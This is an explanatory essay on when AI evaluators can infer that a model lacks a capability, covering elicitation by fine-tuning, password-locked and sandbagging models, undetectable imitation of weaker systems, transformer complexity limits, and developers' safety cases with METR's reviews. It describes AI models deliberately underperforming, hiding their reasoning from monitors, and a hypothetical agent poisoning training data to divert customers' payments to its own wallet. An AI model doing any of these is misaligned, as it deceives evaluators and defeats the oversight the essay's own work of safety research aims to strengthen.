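The number of parameters that must be trained also depends on the training method. With supervised fine-tuning, training the same 13 parameters brought the GSM8K score only to 83%, and training 120 brought it to 84%. Morris and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They suggest that this is because supervised fine-tuning makes the model copy every detail of a demonstration, relevant or not. An evaluator who used only supervised fine-tuning could see that the model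 needed a large update and wrongly conclude that she was teaching it mathematics.

Both of these criteria can also fail in the other direction, because a model can learn an easy skill with little training even if it lacked that skill before. *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of teaching a model to behave harmfully whenever the date 2024 appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, an old and weak model, could probably learn this.

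If a model gets much better at mathematics after training on a few coding examples, it could probably already do the mathematics, because the examples contain very little of it. Greenblatt and colleagues tested a model that had been trained to do badly at both subjects unless the prompt contained a password. Training it on demonstrations from one subject also helped restore its performance on the other. Improvement often spread between subjects even when each had its own password, though on MMLU the amount varied with the subject.

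An improvement on new questions of the same kind is much weaker evidence that the model already had the ability, since a student who has just learned long division can also do sums that weren't in the lesson. But a model may have had the ability even if gains from training on one test don't carry over to another. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, the sandbagging models recovered when they were trained on the test in question, but not when they were trained on tests where they weren't underperforming or trained not to refuse.

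The evaluator therefore faces a dilemma, which *When does capability elicitation bound risk* also describes. If she trains the model on tasks very close to the test, she may teach it the skill she is testing for. If she trains on different tasks, a model that underperforms only on the test may continue to do so.

To test whether extra training taught a model a skill or revealed one it already had, an evaluator can give the same examples to a second model that she knows lacks the skill. If only the first model improves, the examples alone can't explain its success. If both improve equally, the training may have taught them both. But it is hard to find a second model that resembles the first in everything except the skill. A weaker model may learn more slowly, which could lead the evaluator to conclude that the first model already had the skill when the training had taught it.

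An evaluator can also keep the same model and vary the training examples. Greenblatt and colleagues were surprised to find that training a locked model on the weak model's poor answers slightly improved its performance on two of the four tasks. Those answers are very unlikely to have taught the locked model to outperform the model that wrote them.

### When the criteria disagree

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment in which each model's training history is known, but it is hard to say what the model could do. The tasks use two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, with 7, 8 and 9 becoming 0, 1 and 2. Applying F and then G to 52817 gives 28175 and then 58175. Each test problem requires a chain of two to four operations that includes both F and G, and the model has to get every intermediate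 string right.

One version of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, learned F and G separately and never saw a chain that mixed them. It carried out each operation almost perfectly when asked for one at a time, but it failed all 64 attempts at each of 150 mixed chains. Anyone who had seen those 9,600 failures would have predicted that the next attempt would fail too.

| Evidence | Result | What it suggests |
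|---|---|---|
| Attempts before further training | 0 successes in 9,600 | Skill missing |
| Reinforcement learning alone | Still 0% | Skill missing |
| Training on 300 example chains | Success rises from 0% to 75% | Skill mostly present |
| The same 300 chains given to a model that had learned only F | Success rises from 0% to 0.3% | Skill mostly present |

It took about three hundred examples to unlock MMLU, where the ability was certainly there beforehand. The comparison with the model that had learned only F shows that the chains were not enough by themselves, and that most of the improvement depended on already knowing G. But the model that knew both had never produced a correct chain, even after 150 rounds of reinforcement learning.

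The sensible description is that the model could do F and G but could not yet combine them unaided. Whether it "had the ability" depends on what help is allowed. With a short program that gave it one operation at a time and passed each result back, the model should get nearly all the chains right with no further training. An evaluator who relied on the 9,600 failures would have missed this.

Other models in the experiment show that two models can have the same score and still differ. Gemma-3-1B, trained in the same way on F and G, also had no successes in 9,600 attempts, yet reinforcement learning raised its success rate to 48%. Qu found in the training records that Gemma had occasionally solved a chain among the practice problems. It had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts, which was enough for the training to build on.

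Testing the parts separately can also mislead. After training on 300 example chains and then reinforcement learning, the three models that had learned only F solved between 17% and 40% of the mixed chains, which require G. Before the reinforcement learning, they could already solve a few chains but scored between 0% and 1% on G by itself. An evaluator who tested only G at that point would have wrongly predicted that they would fail every chain. These are small models and artificial tasks, and mathematics or chemistry doesn't divide so neatly into parts.

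### Does the difference matter for safety?

There is a good argument that the difference between revealing a skill and teaching it often doesn't matter. If someone can download a model and, for a few hundred dollars, train it to help with a cyberattack, the harm to the victims is the same either way. The risk depends on what people could get the model to do and what resources they would need. Donoway and colleagues themselves say the distinction matters largely because someone with few resources may be able to bring out a hidden ability, whereas teaching a missing one requires more information. On this view, the distinction is only a rough guide to the resources needed, and evaluators would do better to measure those directly.

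The obvious reply is that without the distinction, every trainable system would have every ability. With enough data and computing power, someone could train the weak chemistry model, or a network of random numbers, to pass the chemistry test. If the possibility of training meant that a system was already able to pass, no failure could show that it lacked an ability.

Li and Liu propose to count only what a model can practically produce within a limited budget for sampling, searching and training, which they call its accessible support. The limit is needed because random sampling could in principle produce almost any text, even without training. On their account, training reveals an ability when it makes behaviour already in the accessible support more frequent, and creates one when it brings new behaviour within reach. The boundary of the accessible support depends on the budget, and they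 don't offer a single way to measure it.

That seems to me the wrong thing to regret, because a budget is exactly what a safety decision needs.

An evaluator can say that a model fails the test after fine-tuning on up to 500 correct demonstrations with $1,000 of computing. Others can check that claim, and it doesn't imply that a network with random weights can do chemistry.

Even with a budget, there are two reasons to ask whether training revealed a skill or taught it. The first is that a novice may not be able to write the demonstrations. A person who can write 500 correct answers to questions about a dangerous procedure probably doesn't need the model's help with it. If an evaluator's expert demonstrations taught the model the skill, her result overstates what a novice could get from the model, unless similar material is easy to find. If one demonstration on a harmless subject was enough,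 a novice could probably get the same result.

The second reason is that a model may do harm when nobody has fine-tuned it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* separates two purposes of elicitation. One is to put an upper bound on what people could do with a model by modifying it or building tools around it. For this purpose, an evaluator can ask whether her team is at least as skilled and well equipped as the people she is worried about, and a skill her team taught the model counts if those people could teach it too. The other is to put an upper bound on what the model might do by itself in ordinary use, if some input brought out behaviour that the tests had missed. A skill that exists only because the evaluator taught it to her own copy poses no danger in that case, because the copy in use never had that training.

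## When does failure establish that a learned system lacks an ability?

Changing the prompt, the budget or the weights can show that a failing model already had the ability. If none of these changes helps, the evaluator still has to decide whether the model lacks the ability or is withholding it. Ahmed Mahran argues in *What Lies Beyond Perception* that the evaluator cannot settle this from behaviour alone unless the model cooperates.

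### Imitating a weaker system

Mahran starts by grouping inputs that a system can't tell apart into cells, which together form the system's partition of all possible inputs. One system is at least as sharp as another if it can tell apart every pair of inputs that the other can. Sometimes neither is at least as sharp as the other, because each can tell apart a pair of inputs that the other can't.

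The argument has one axiom, that a system's reply depends on the input only through what the system perceives. In symbols,

β(s) = E(P(s)),

where P turns an input s into a percept, E turns the percept into a reply, and β is the resulting behaviour. A system therefore gives the same reply to any two inputs in the same cell. The axiom also excludes memory carried over from one question to the next, and it treats the random seed as part of the input. Mahran lets E be any rule at all, however hard it would be to compute.

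Suppose a test has four questions about reactions, one for each combination of two starting materials and two catalysts, and all four have different answers. A coarse system distinguishes the questions only by starting material, so its partition has two cells with two questions in each. A sharp system also distinguishes them by catalyst, so each question has its own cell.

| Question | Correct answer | Coarse system | Sharp system, trying | Sharp system, imitating |
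|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material 1, catalyst X | a | a | a | a |
| Material 1, catalyst Y | b | a | b | a |
| Material 2, catalyst X | c | c | c | c |
| Material 2, catalyst Y | d | c | d | c |

The coarse system can't tell the two questions about material 1 apart, so it has to give the same answer to both. Their correct answers differ, so it gets at least one wrong. The same is true for material 2, so it can't score more than two. The sharp system can score four, but it can also ignore the catalyst and give exactly the coarse system's answers, because a system can always ignore a distinction that it perceives.

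An evaluator who sees the answers a, a, c and c can't tell whether the system is unable to distinguish the catalysts or is a sharper system imitating one that can't. More questions won't help as long as the imitation stays exact. Mahran proves this for any imitator at least as sharp as its target and any evaluator who sees only behaviour, however perceptive she is. To conclude that the system can't tell the catalysts apart, she has to assume that it would have answered correctly if it could. Effort alone doesn't guarantee this, because a chemist who is trying can see that two catalysts differ and still not know what either one does.

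Asking a model whether it can distinguish two inputs doesn't settle whether it can. A test that depends on the difference will expose a false claim that it can, but no behavioural test will refute a false claim that it can't, because the model can respond as if the inputs were the same.

A system can also fail a test without sandbagging. Mahran describes a test in which a system must return a solution with the same final digit as a worked solution, and the judge looks only at that digit. One system can follow the reasoning but hides this, and it passes every time because the judge never checks the reasoning. An honest system fails because it misreads every 8 as a 3. Someone who took failure as evidence of concealment would suspect only the honest system.

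The theory covers only the ability to tell inputs apart, which limits what it can establish about language models. Mahran counts every route from input to output as perception, including copying. A model that can repeat any prompt word for word can therefore tell all prompts apart, and no evaluator can draw finer distinctions between them. The weak chemistry model gets a hundred questions wrong because it can't work out the answers, not because it confuses one question with another. The theory doesn't represent that kind of inability.

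The proof also shows only that a rule for perfect imitation exists. A real model would have to find and compute that rule, which means knowing how the weaker system would answer anything the evaluator might ask. This is easy if the weaker system refuses everything, but much harder if the model must reproduce one particular weak chemist's mistakes on questions nobody has seen before. The theorem therefore implies that failure can't make an evaluator certain the ability is missing, but it gives little information about how probable that is. If an evaluator has good reason to think that a model isn't sandbagging, or couldn't imitate a weaker system that well, its failures still count as evidence.

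### From a sample to a whole family of tasks

Even if a model cooperates, the evaluator has tested it on only some of the questions her conclusion covers. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, work out when a finite number of queries is enough. They use "capability" to mean a summary of how a model actually responds across a family of tasks, which is closer to what we have been calling performance. An evaluator could therefore certify that the chemistry model that refuses every question would score zero on all chemistry questions, without showing that it lacked the ability to answer them.

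Average scores are easy to estimate. If the evaluator draws questions at random from the family, 738 are enough to estimate the average score to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound. The number doesn't depend on the size of the family or on how the model works.

Estimating averages for m groups of tasks at once, such as m branches of chemistry, can be much more expensive. If the groups have no questions in common, she needs roughly m times as many queries. If they overlap, one answer can count towards several groups. Wu and colleagues have the evaluator draw every question from a single distribution q. To estimate the average for a group with distribution p, she multiplies the result on each question z by p(z)/q(z). The number of queries needed is then at most proportional to

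(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²,

where ε is the error she will accept and δ is the chance of exceeding it. V measures how far the groups differ from the best common source. It is the smallest value, over all choices of q, of the largest χ²(p‖q) among the groups, where χ²(p‖q) is the average of (p/q − 1)² over questions drawn from q. If each group is a different half of one question bank, she can draw evenly from the whole bank. Each weight is then 0 or 2, and V is at most 1. With δ at 0.05, going from ten such groups to a thousand less than doubles the number of queries in the formula.

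Certifying that a model succeeds on *none* of the tasks in a family is far harder. Wu and colleagues consider small circuits that read n bits and output 0 or 1. Let 1 stand for a success (they use it for an error, but the mathematics is the same). One circuit outputs 0 on every input. Another outputs 1 on a hidden block of W consecutive inputs and 0 elsewhere. An evaluator who makes T queries finds the block with probability at most about TW/2ⁿ. With 40-bit inputs, a block of 201 inputs and a billion queries, she has at least about an 82% chance of seeing only failures from the second circuit. Knowing that the circuit is small doesn't help her, because a small circuit can check whether an input lies between two numbers.

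A system that succeeds on only a few hundred of a trillion inputs isn't reliable across the whole family, but those successes matter if somebody knows which inputs produce them. A password-locked model is similar, since it shows its skill only on prompts that contain the password.

Knowing more about how the model works can make certification possible again. Suppose the evaluator knows that a model computes some parity function, meaning that it outputs whether an odd number of certain input bits are 1. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a single wrong answer proves that the model is computing the wrong function and will be wrong on half of all inputs. A model computing the wrong function has less than one chance in a million of answering 20 random questions correctly. Nobody knows of a comparable rule for how a language model's chemistry mistakes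 are distributed.

### When no system could succeed

An evaluator doesn't need the system's cooperation if she can show that nothing it might have done would have led to success. The simplest case is missing information. Suppose a computer picks a 20-bit number at random and the model has to name it. However skilled the model is and however hard it tries, its chance of being right is one in 2²⁰, or 1,048,576.

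The chance rises to k/2²⁰ with k different guesses. If the setup leaks b bits about the number, the chance on a single guess can rise as high as 2ᵇ/2²⁰, so a 12-bit leak could raise it to 1 in 256. The evaluator therefore has to rule out anything that could reveal the number, such as a log file the model can read or a random number generator seeded with the time of day.

When a test asks for a number that the model has no way to know, failure establishes that it is unable to answer. But every other system would fail for the same reason, as would a chemist with a Nobel Prize, so the failure doesn't help to tell a strong model from a weak one. The model lacks the opportunity to give the right answer, since it could repeat the number if someone told it.

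Information can also be lost before it reaches the model. If software shrinks every photograph first, two photographs that differ only in fine detail may reach the model as identical lists of numbers. Mahran's axiom then implies that the model must treat both alike, whether or not it cooperates. It may still do better with the full-sized photographs.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

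Most language models are transformers, which produce each token in a forward pass, a single run through a fixed number of layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) explains that a transformer does a vast amount of work in parallel during a forward pass but can do only a limited number of steps in sequence. It should therefore be unable to do tasks that need a long sequence of steps, unless it can write down intermediate results.

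Computer scientists use Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates such as AND, OR and NOT, to describe precisely what some learned systems cannot compute. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from its inputs to its output. AC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs, and whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which check whether most of their inputs are 1. As *LED* (2026) summarises, a transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers without intermediate steps can solve only problems in AC⁰ if its numerical precision is constant, and only problems in TC⁰ if its precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

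One problem outside AC⁰ is parity, deciding whether a string of N bits contains an odd number of 1s. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, cites a 1986 theorem that a circuit of depth h needs at least

2^(c × N^(1/(h−1)))

gates to compute parity, for some positive constant c. For a fixed h, this eventually outgrows every polynomial. So no transformer with constant precision and a fixed number of layers can compute parity in one pass for inputs of every length. The proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

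The theorem may still be useless for predicting what a particular model will do. With a depth of 101 and a million bits, N^(1/100) is only about 1.15, so if c were 1, the theorem would require just three gates. It guarantees failure only on sufficiently long inputs, which may be far longer than any real prompt.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) finds the same weakness in a theorem about transformers themselves. A transformer with L layers must fail at a task that applies L functions in sequence if

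H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of attention heads, d their dimension, p the number of bits of precision and n the length of the input. A single layer with one head of dimension 64 and 16-bit precision has H × d × p = 1,024. The theorem then applies only to inputs of at least 1,024¹⁶ tokens, or more than 10⁴⁸. With more layers, they would have to be longer still.

Experiments can show where the failures begin. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, trained small transformers to combine rotations. A regular icosahedron, the shape of a twenty-sided die, looks the same after any of 60 rotations. The model receives a list of these rotations and must name the single rotation that has the same effect as performing them in order. Guessing succeeds one time in 60. No transformer with a fixed number of layers can do this task in one pass for lists of every length if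 TC⁰ differs from a larger class called NC¹, in which a circuit's depth may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) uses the same conjecture to show that such a transformer cannot find the end of a chain of links in one pass.

Without written steps, models with two layers could follow about 8 rotations, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight layers about 110. Their training included the correct running result at every position, so a lack of guidance doesn't explain why they failed on longer lists.

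Models that wrote down the running result after each rotation got every list right, up to the longest tested, which had 128 rotations. Each written token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the length of the list. Parity can be computed the same way. Given the bits 1, 0, 1, 1, a model can write the running parities 1, 1, 0, 1, each of which depends only on the previous parity and the next bit.

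When the researchers replaced the written results with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%, about the 1.67% expected from guessing. Filler had helped Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts, presumably because it allowed more work in parallel, but this task needs more steps in sequence. Models that wrote down only some of the running results also did no better than guessing.

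The number of steps a transformer needs to write depends on the task. According to *LED*, a transformer stays within the AC⁰ and TC⁰ limits if the number of steps it writes grows with the logarithm of the input's length. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that if the number of steps is proportional to the input's length, a transformer can recognise any pattern that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can.

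These theorems don't explain every failure that seems to fit them. He and colleagues also described the rotation task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. On lists of four rotations, the largest model was right 62% of the time with written reasoning, but no model exceeded 3% without it. Yet a small transformer with four layers can follow 30 rotations without writing anything. Without written reasoning, the Qwen models also failed on two other sets of 60 operations, which shallow circuits can handle for lists of any length. It is therefore more likely that the Qwen models hadn't learned to do the task without writing than that their architecture prevented it. That would still be a lack of ability in that setup, but suitable training might remove it.

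Some proofs show only that a system must fail on at least one input. As He and colleagues point out, a shallow circuit may still succeed on nearly all other inputs. If ability means reliable success, such a proof doesn't show that the system lacks the ability.

### Proofs that depend on a conjecture

3-SAT is the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. There are 2ⁿ combinations to try. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) is that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(εn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed ε above 0. A stronger version, SETH, is that as the conditions get longer, no algorithm can do much better than trying all the combinations.

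In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted both. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of n. Results that relied on either hypothesis, including some about model architectures, lost that support.

Most of the architecture results concern attention, the operation in which a transformer compares each token with the others. Doing this directly for n tokens takes about n² comparisons. *Subquadratic Algorithms and Hardness for Attention with Any Temperature* (2025) used SETH to show that no algorithm can be much faster in general, even when the vectors representing the tokens are very short. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) cites a similar result for longer vectors. *Fundamental Limitations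 on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) used conjectures from the same field to show that architectures faster than quadratic time cannot perform certain comparisons between documents that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can.

The quadratic lower bounds for attention could still hold without SETH. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) traces them to a different conjecture, about orthogonal vectors. Given two lists of n vectors made up of 0s and 1s, the problem is to find a vector from each list such that the two never have a 1 in the same position. The conjecture is that no algorithm can do this much faster than checking all n² pairs. SETH implies the conjecture, so losing SETH removes one reason to believe it, but the conjecture doesn't imply SETH and can still be true. Chukhin notes that it remains open and that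 nobody knows how to use the new algorithms to solve the problem quickly.

Chukhin also proves, without assuming any conjecture, that exhaustive search for orthogonal vectors is nearly optimal among circuits of any fixed depth, for large enough n and vectors that are not too short. This gives the conjecture some support, but only for a restricted kind of computation. The limits on parity and rotations don't rely on ETH or SETH, so the refutations don't affect them.

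Many results outside machine learning also still hold in a slightly weaker form. Brunner and colleagues show that a hypothesis from 1990, which the new algorithms don't contradict, can replace ETH in many proofs. For 3-SAT formulas that can be drawn without crossing lines, ETH had ruled out algorithms that take 2^(o(√n)) steps. The older hypothesis rules out 2^(O(n^(1/2−ε))) steps for every ε above 0.

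An evaluator who uses a conditional proof should therefore name the conjecture it depends on, say how confident she is in it, and check what kind of limit the proof sets. The attention bounds set a minimum time for a computation, so they show inability only when the system has less time than that.

### Failures that follow difficulty

Evaluators rarely have a proof that a system cannot do the tasks they care about, so they usually have to rely on patterns of failure. A failure is better evidence of inability if it depends on the task's demands and not on incentives. The rotation experiment is an unusually clear example, because the length at which the models began to fail increased with the number of layers. Voudouris and colleagues point out that an evaluator can establish such a pattern without knowing the mechanism, just as an engineer can measure the force that breaks a glass without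 explaining why it breaks at that force.

A sandbagging model can produce the same pattern of failures as a model that lacks the ability. The pattern is therefore stronger evidence of inability if fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations doesn't change where the model starts to fail.

### Can internal evidence show absence?

An evaluator who probes a model's activations to avoid the problem of cooperation may still miss a distinction that the model represents. Suppose a model represents each reaction by two numbers, (1, 0) for catalyst X and (1, 1) for catalyst Y, and a probe reads only the first number. The probe gives the same reading for both catalysts, although the model represents them differently. Mahran concludes that a probe can show that a distinction is present, but can show that it is absent only if the probe preserves all the information in the representation.

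Real probes lose information. For example, the linear probe for GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting did not capture information about success that a small neural network extracted from the same activations.

In principle, internal evidence could prove that a model cannot tell two inputs apart. If the inputs produced identical values in every part of the model that affects the output, the model would have to treat them alike, even if it were sandbagging. But language models can usually copy their prompts, which requires different prompts to produce different internal values. Most abilities depend on whether the model can do anything useful with that difference. To show that it can't, an evaluator would need to understand the computation that leads to the answer, including any written steps, which probing one layer doesn't provide.

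Another approach is to add random noise to the model's weights, as Tice and colleagues did in experiments that Mahran reviews. Noise normally makes a model worse. But when models were instructed to underperform, suitable amounts of noise significantly raised the score in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably by disrupting whatever was causing the underperformance. An increase is therefore good evidence of a hidden ability. The lack of an increase is weaker evidence of inability, because noise may destroy a difficult skill before it destroys whatever is suppressing it.

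Evidence from a model's internals can raise or lower the probability that the model has an ability, but at present it can't establish that the model lacks a complex ability such as skill at chemistry.

### Conditions for inferring inability

If missing information or an architectural limit makes success impossible, the evaluator doesn't have to rule out refusals or sandbagging. She still has to check that the limit applies to a model of that size, to inputs as long as those in the test, and to the number of written steps the model can use.

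In all other cases, she needs to rule out each of the explanations on the right.

| Condition | Rival explanation it excludes |
|---|---|
| The claim specifies the system, the range of setups, the success rate that counts as able and any budget for further training. | The model lacked only the opportunity, or could succeed under conditions that the claim was never meant to cover. |
| The test supplies the information needed, and the marking accepts correct answers. | The test was impossible, or the scoring was faulty. |
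| The model's output is directed at the task. | The model refused, or a filter blocked the question. |
| Better prompts, more attempts, suitable tools and larger budgets no longer help. | The evaluator under-elicited the model. |
| Comparable models known to have the ability pass in the same setup. | The test rarely detects the ability even when it is present. |
| The failures come from varied questions, drawn at random from the family in the claim. | One fault caused all the failures, or the questions were unrepresentative. |
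| Success falls as demands increase and doesn't change with incentives. | The model could do the task but was not inclined to. |
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations, within the stated budget, doesn't bring success, and there is separate reason to think that the model is not resisting it. | The model was sandbagging. |

The last condition is the hardest to meet, because some models may resist fine-tuning and no behavioural test of an unchanged model can detect a perfect imitation of a weaker one. The evaluator therefore has to judge how likely it is that the model could and would imitate a weaker one this well. If she thinks this is very unlikely and the other conditions hold, she can reasonably conclude that the model lacks the ability.

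## How do safety evaluations argue from failure to inability?

Before releasing a model, a developer may argue that it is safe because it cannot do serious harm, even with nothing to stop it. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. Most of the evidence for it consists of failed tests, so the argument is only as strong as the inference that a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested.

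Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, explain how to argue from a system's failure on a test to its inability. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular use. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the system's developers did not intend. At the time, developers relied mainly on inability arguments to show that their models could not cause a catastrophe.

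### The steps and their assumptions

According to Balesni and colleagues, most dangerous-capability evaluations follow the same procedure, even when evaluators leave parts of it unstated:

1. Work out how the system could cause harm, and draw a graph of the capabilities it would need and how they depend on each other.
2. Write tasks that measure those capabilities.
3. Run the tasks and estimate the probability that the model can do each one.
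4. Combine the estimates into a probability that the model has the dangerous capability.

In their main example, an AI company wants an agent to write training data for other models, such as one that turns a customer's invoices into spreadsheets. The agent could poison the data by replacing some payment addresses with the address of a cryptocurrency wallet it controls. A model trained on that data would misdirect the customer's money.

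The table gives the assumption behind each step. The fifth is not from their list, and the examples of what could go wrong are invented.

| Step | Assumption | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| List the capabilities | The list covers every route to the harm. | Evaluators think of altered addresses but not of altered amounts. |
| Write the tasks | The tasks cover the whole list, or failure on them reliably predicts failure on the rest. | No task tests whether the agent can create a wallet offline. |
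| Write the tasks | The tasks are realistic enough to predict behaviour in real use. | The test has 50 invoices and the real job has 50,000. |
| Run the tasks | Elicitation brings out nearly the best the model can do, and the model isn't sandbagging. | The agent runs out of tokens, or fails on purpose. |
| Combine the results | The calculation allows for failures with a common cause. | One broken tool makes the agent fail ten tasks, which count as ten separate failures. |

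An able model can fail if even one assumption is false. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure of each of the first four assumptions, independently, and an able model would pass only if all four were true. An able model's chance of passing is then 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If she began with a 0.3 probability that the model was able, a failure would lower that probability only to 0.13. If she were 99% sure of each assumption, the failure would lower it to 0.017.

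Balesni and colleagues suggest three ways to argue that a model isn't sandbagging. Evaluators can show that it lacks the skills to sandbag, monitor its reasoning for signs of sandbagging, or take steps to prevent it. The first is another inability argument, so it needs tests that the model couldn't have sandbagged. The second works only if the model can't hide or disguise its reasoning.

To prevent sandbagging, they propose fine-tuning the model on good demonstrations. The demonstrations have to suit the model. If it is best at solving physics problems by simulation, training it on exact derivations will push it towards a method it uses less well. Tasks with many steps are also difficult, because the model's earlier actions soon put it in situations unlike those in the demonstrations. Nobody knew whether an advanced model could detect the difference and go back to sandbagging.

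They also recommend testing models each time general capability rises by a set amount. If three successive models completed 10%, 20% and 30% of a set of dangerous tasks, and a fourth that was better at everything else completed 5%, the drop would be a reason to investigate. This check works only if the dangerous capability normally improves smoothly.

Balesni and colleagues try to make an inability argument for the hypothetical invoice agent, but the argument fails. The evaluators fine-tune the underlying model on half of their tests for harmful capabilities, and it then passes many of the tests in the other half. They also simulate the job and instruct the agent to carry out the wallet attack, which succeeds about half the time. This rules out the claim that the agent is unable to carry out the attack, but it doesn't show whether the agent would attack on its own initiative, because it was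 following instructions.

### Developers' rules for ruling out a capability

The large developers have published frameworks that set capability levels at which a model needs stronger safeguards. To treat a model as below such a level, the developer has to rule the capability out. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required testers to show that people with a realistic attacker's resources could not get sufficiently useful results from the model. Attackers might bypass a model's refusals or steal its weights, so Anthropic committed to testing versions without refusal training. It would also consider what tools, fine-tuning and expert prompting could add. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework called for testing a version that almost never refused, with the strongest settings and the best available code around the model.

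Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers should elicit a model's capabilities as well as realistic misusers could and minimise the risk of sandbagging. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models since August 2026. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model's availability.

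A model that fails today may pass in six months, after more training or with better tools. Developers therefore set a warning level below the dangerous one as a safety margin. The first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, called for new tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. It set the margin at a sixfold increase, so a model just below the warning level at one test would still be short of the dangerous level at the next. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 also planned early-warning tests with a buffer, and the EU code requires a margin without fixing its size. A margin measured in compute protects only against progress that comes from compute, and reasoning models have shown that progress also has other sources.

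The same frameworks include rules for when a developer may skip a full test. Under the October 2024 policy, Anthropic could skip it if a model was not notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. "Notably" meant a fourfold increase in effective compute, judged by automated tests in the risky subjects, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Comparing each model with the last fully assessed one prevents small increases from adding up unnoticed. For example, three successive 1.8-fold increases amount to a 5.8-fold increase, so the third model would need a full assessment.

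Developers also extend a finding from one model to others. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a specified scope. A later assessment covered Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". A developer that skips a test because a stronger model failed it has predicted the weaker model's failure without observing it. The prediction is reasonable as long as "weaker" refers to the skill being tested. A model with a lower overall score may still be better at breaking into networks if its developer trained it for that.

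Sometimes a developer cannot establish whether a model has a capability. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards without having determined that the model needed them, because it could no longer rule out that it did. A rule like this puts the burden of proof on the claim of inability. It also gives the developer a reason to improve an inconclusive test, since the stricter safeguards apply until inability is shown.

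### Right conclusion, weak argument

METR has more than once accepted the conclusion of an Anthropic risk report while finding the evidence inadequate. In May 2026, it examined Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development (METR, 2026). Part of the evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

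On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The missing reports are evidence of inability only to the extent that people tried to automate those fields and would have reported success publicly.

In its next report, in August, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for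 confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

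If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capability, it will rise as they improve unless alignment or safeguards improve too. METR's position also has some tension in it, because an evaluator who can't rule out misalignment can't rule out sandbagging, which would make the models look less capable than they are. This doesn't defeat the position, since some evidence of limited capability comes from ordinary work, where a model would have to underperform for months in front of thousands of users. Anthropic evidently sees the problem. The first claim in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation the report lists is that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

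In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered another part of the same document. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold includes a margin, so that the warning comes before the danger. But a developer whose model may have crossed the threshold can no longer argue that the model is safely below it.

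Inability arguments also lose their evidence when models stop failing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal blog, notes that models now score too close to the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research for the tests to measure further progress. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's capabilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, and METR could not establish a bound.

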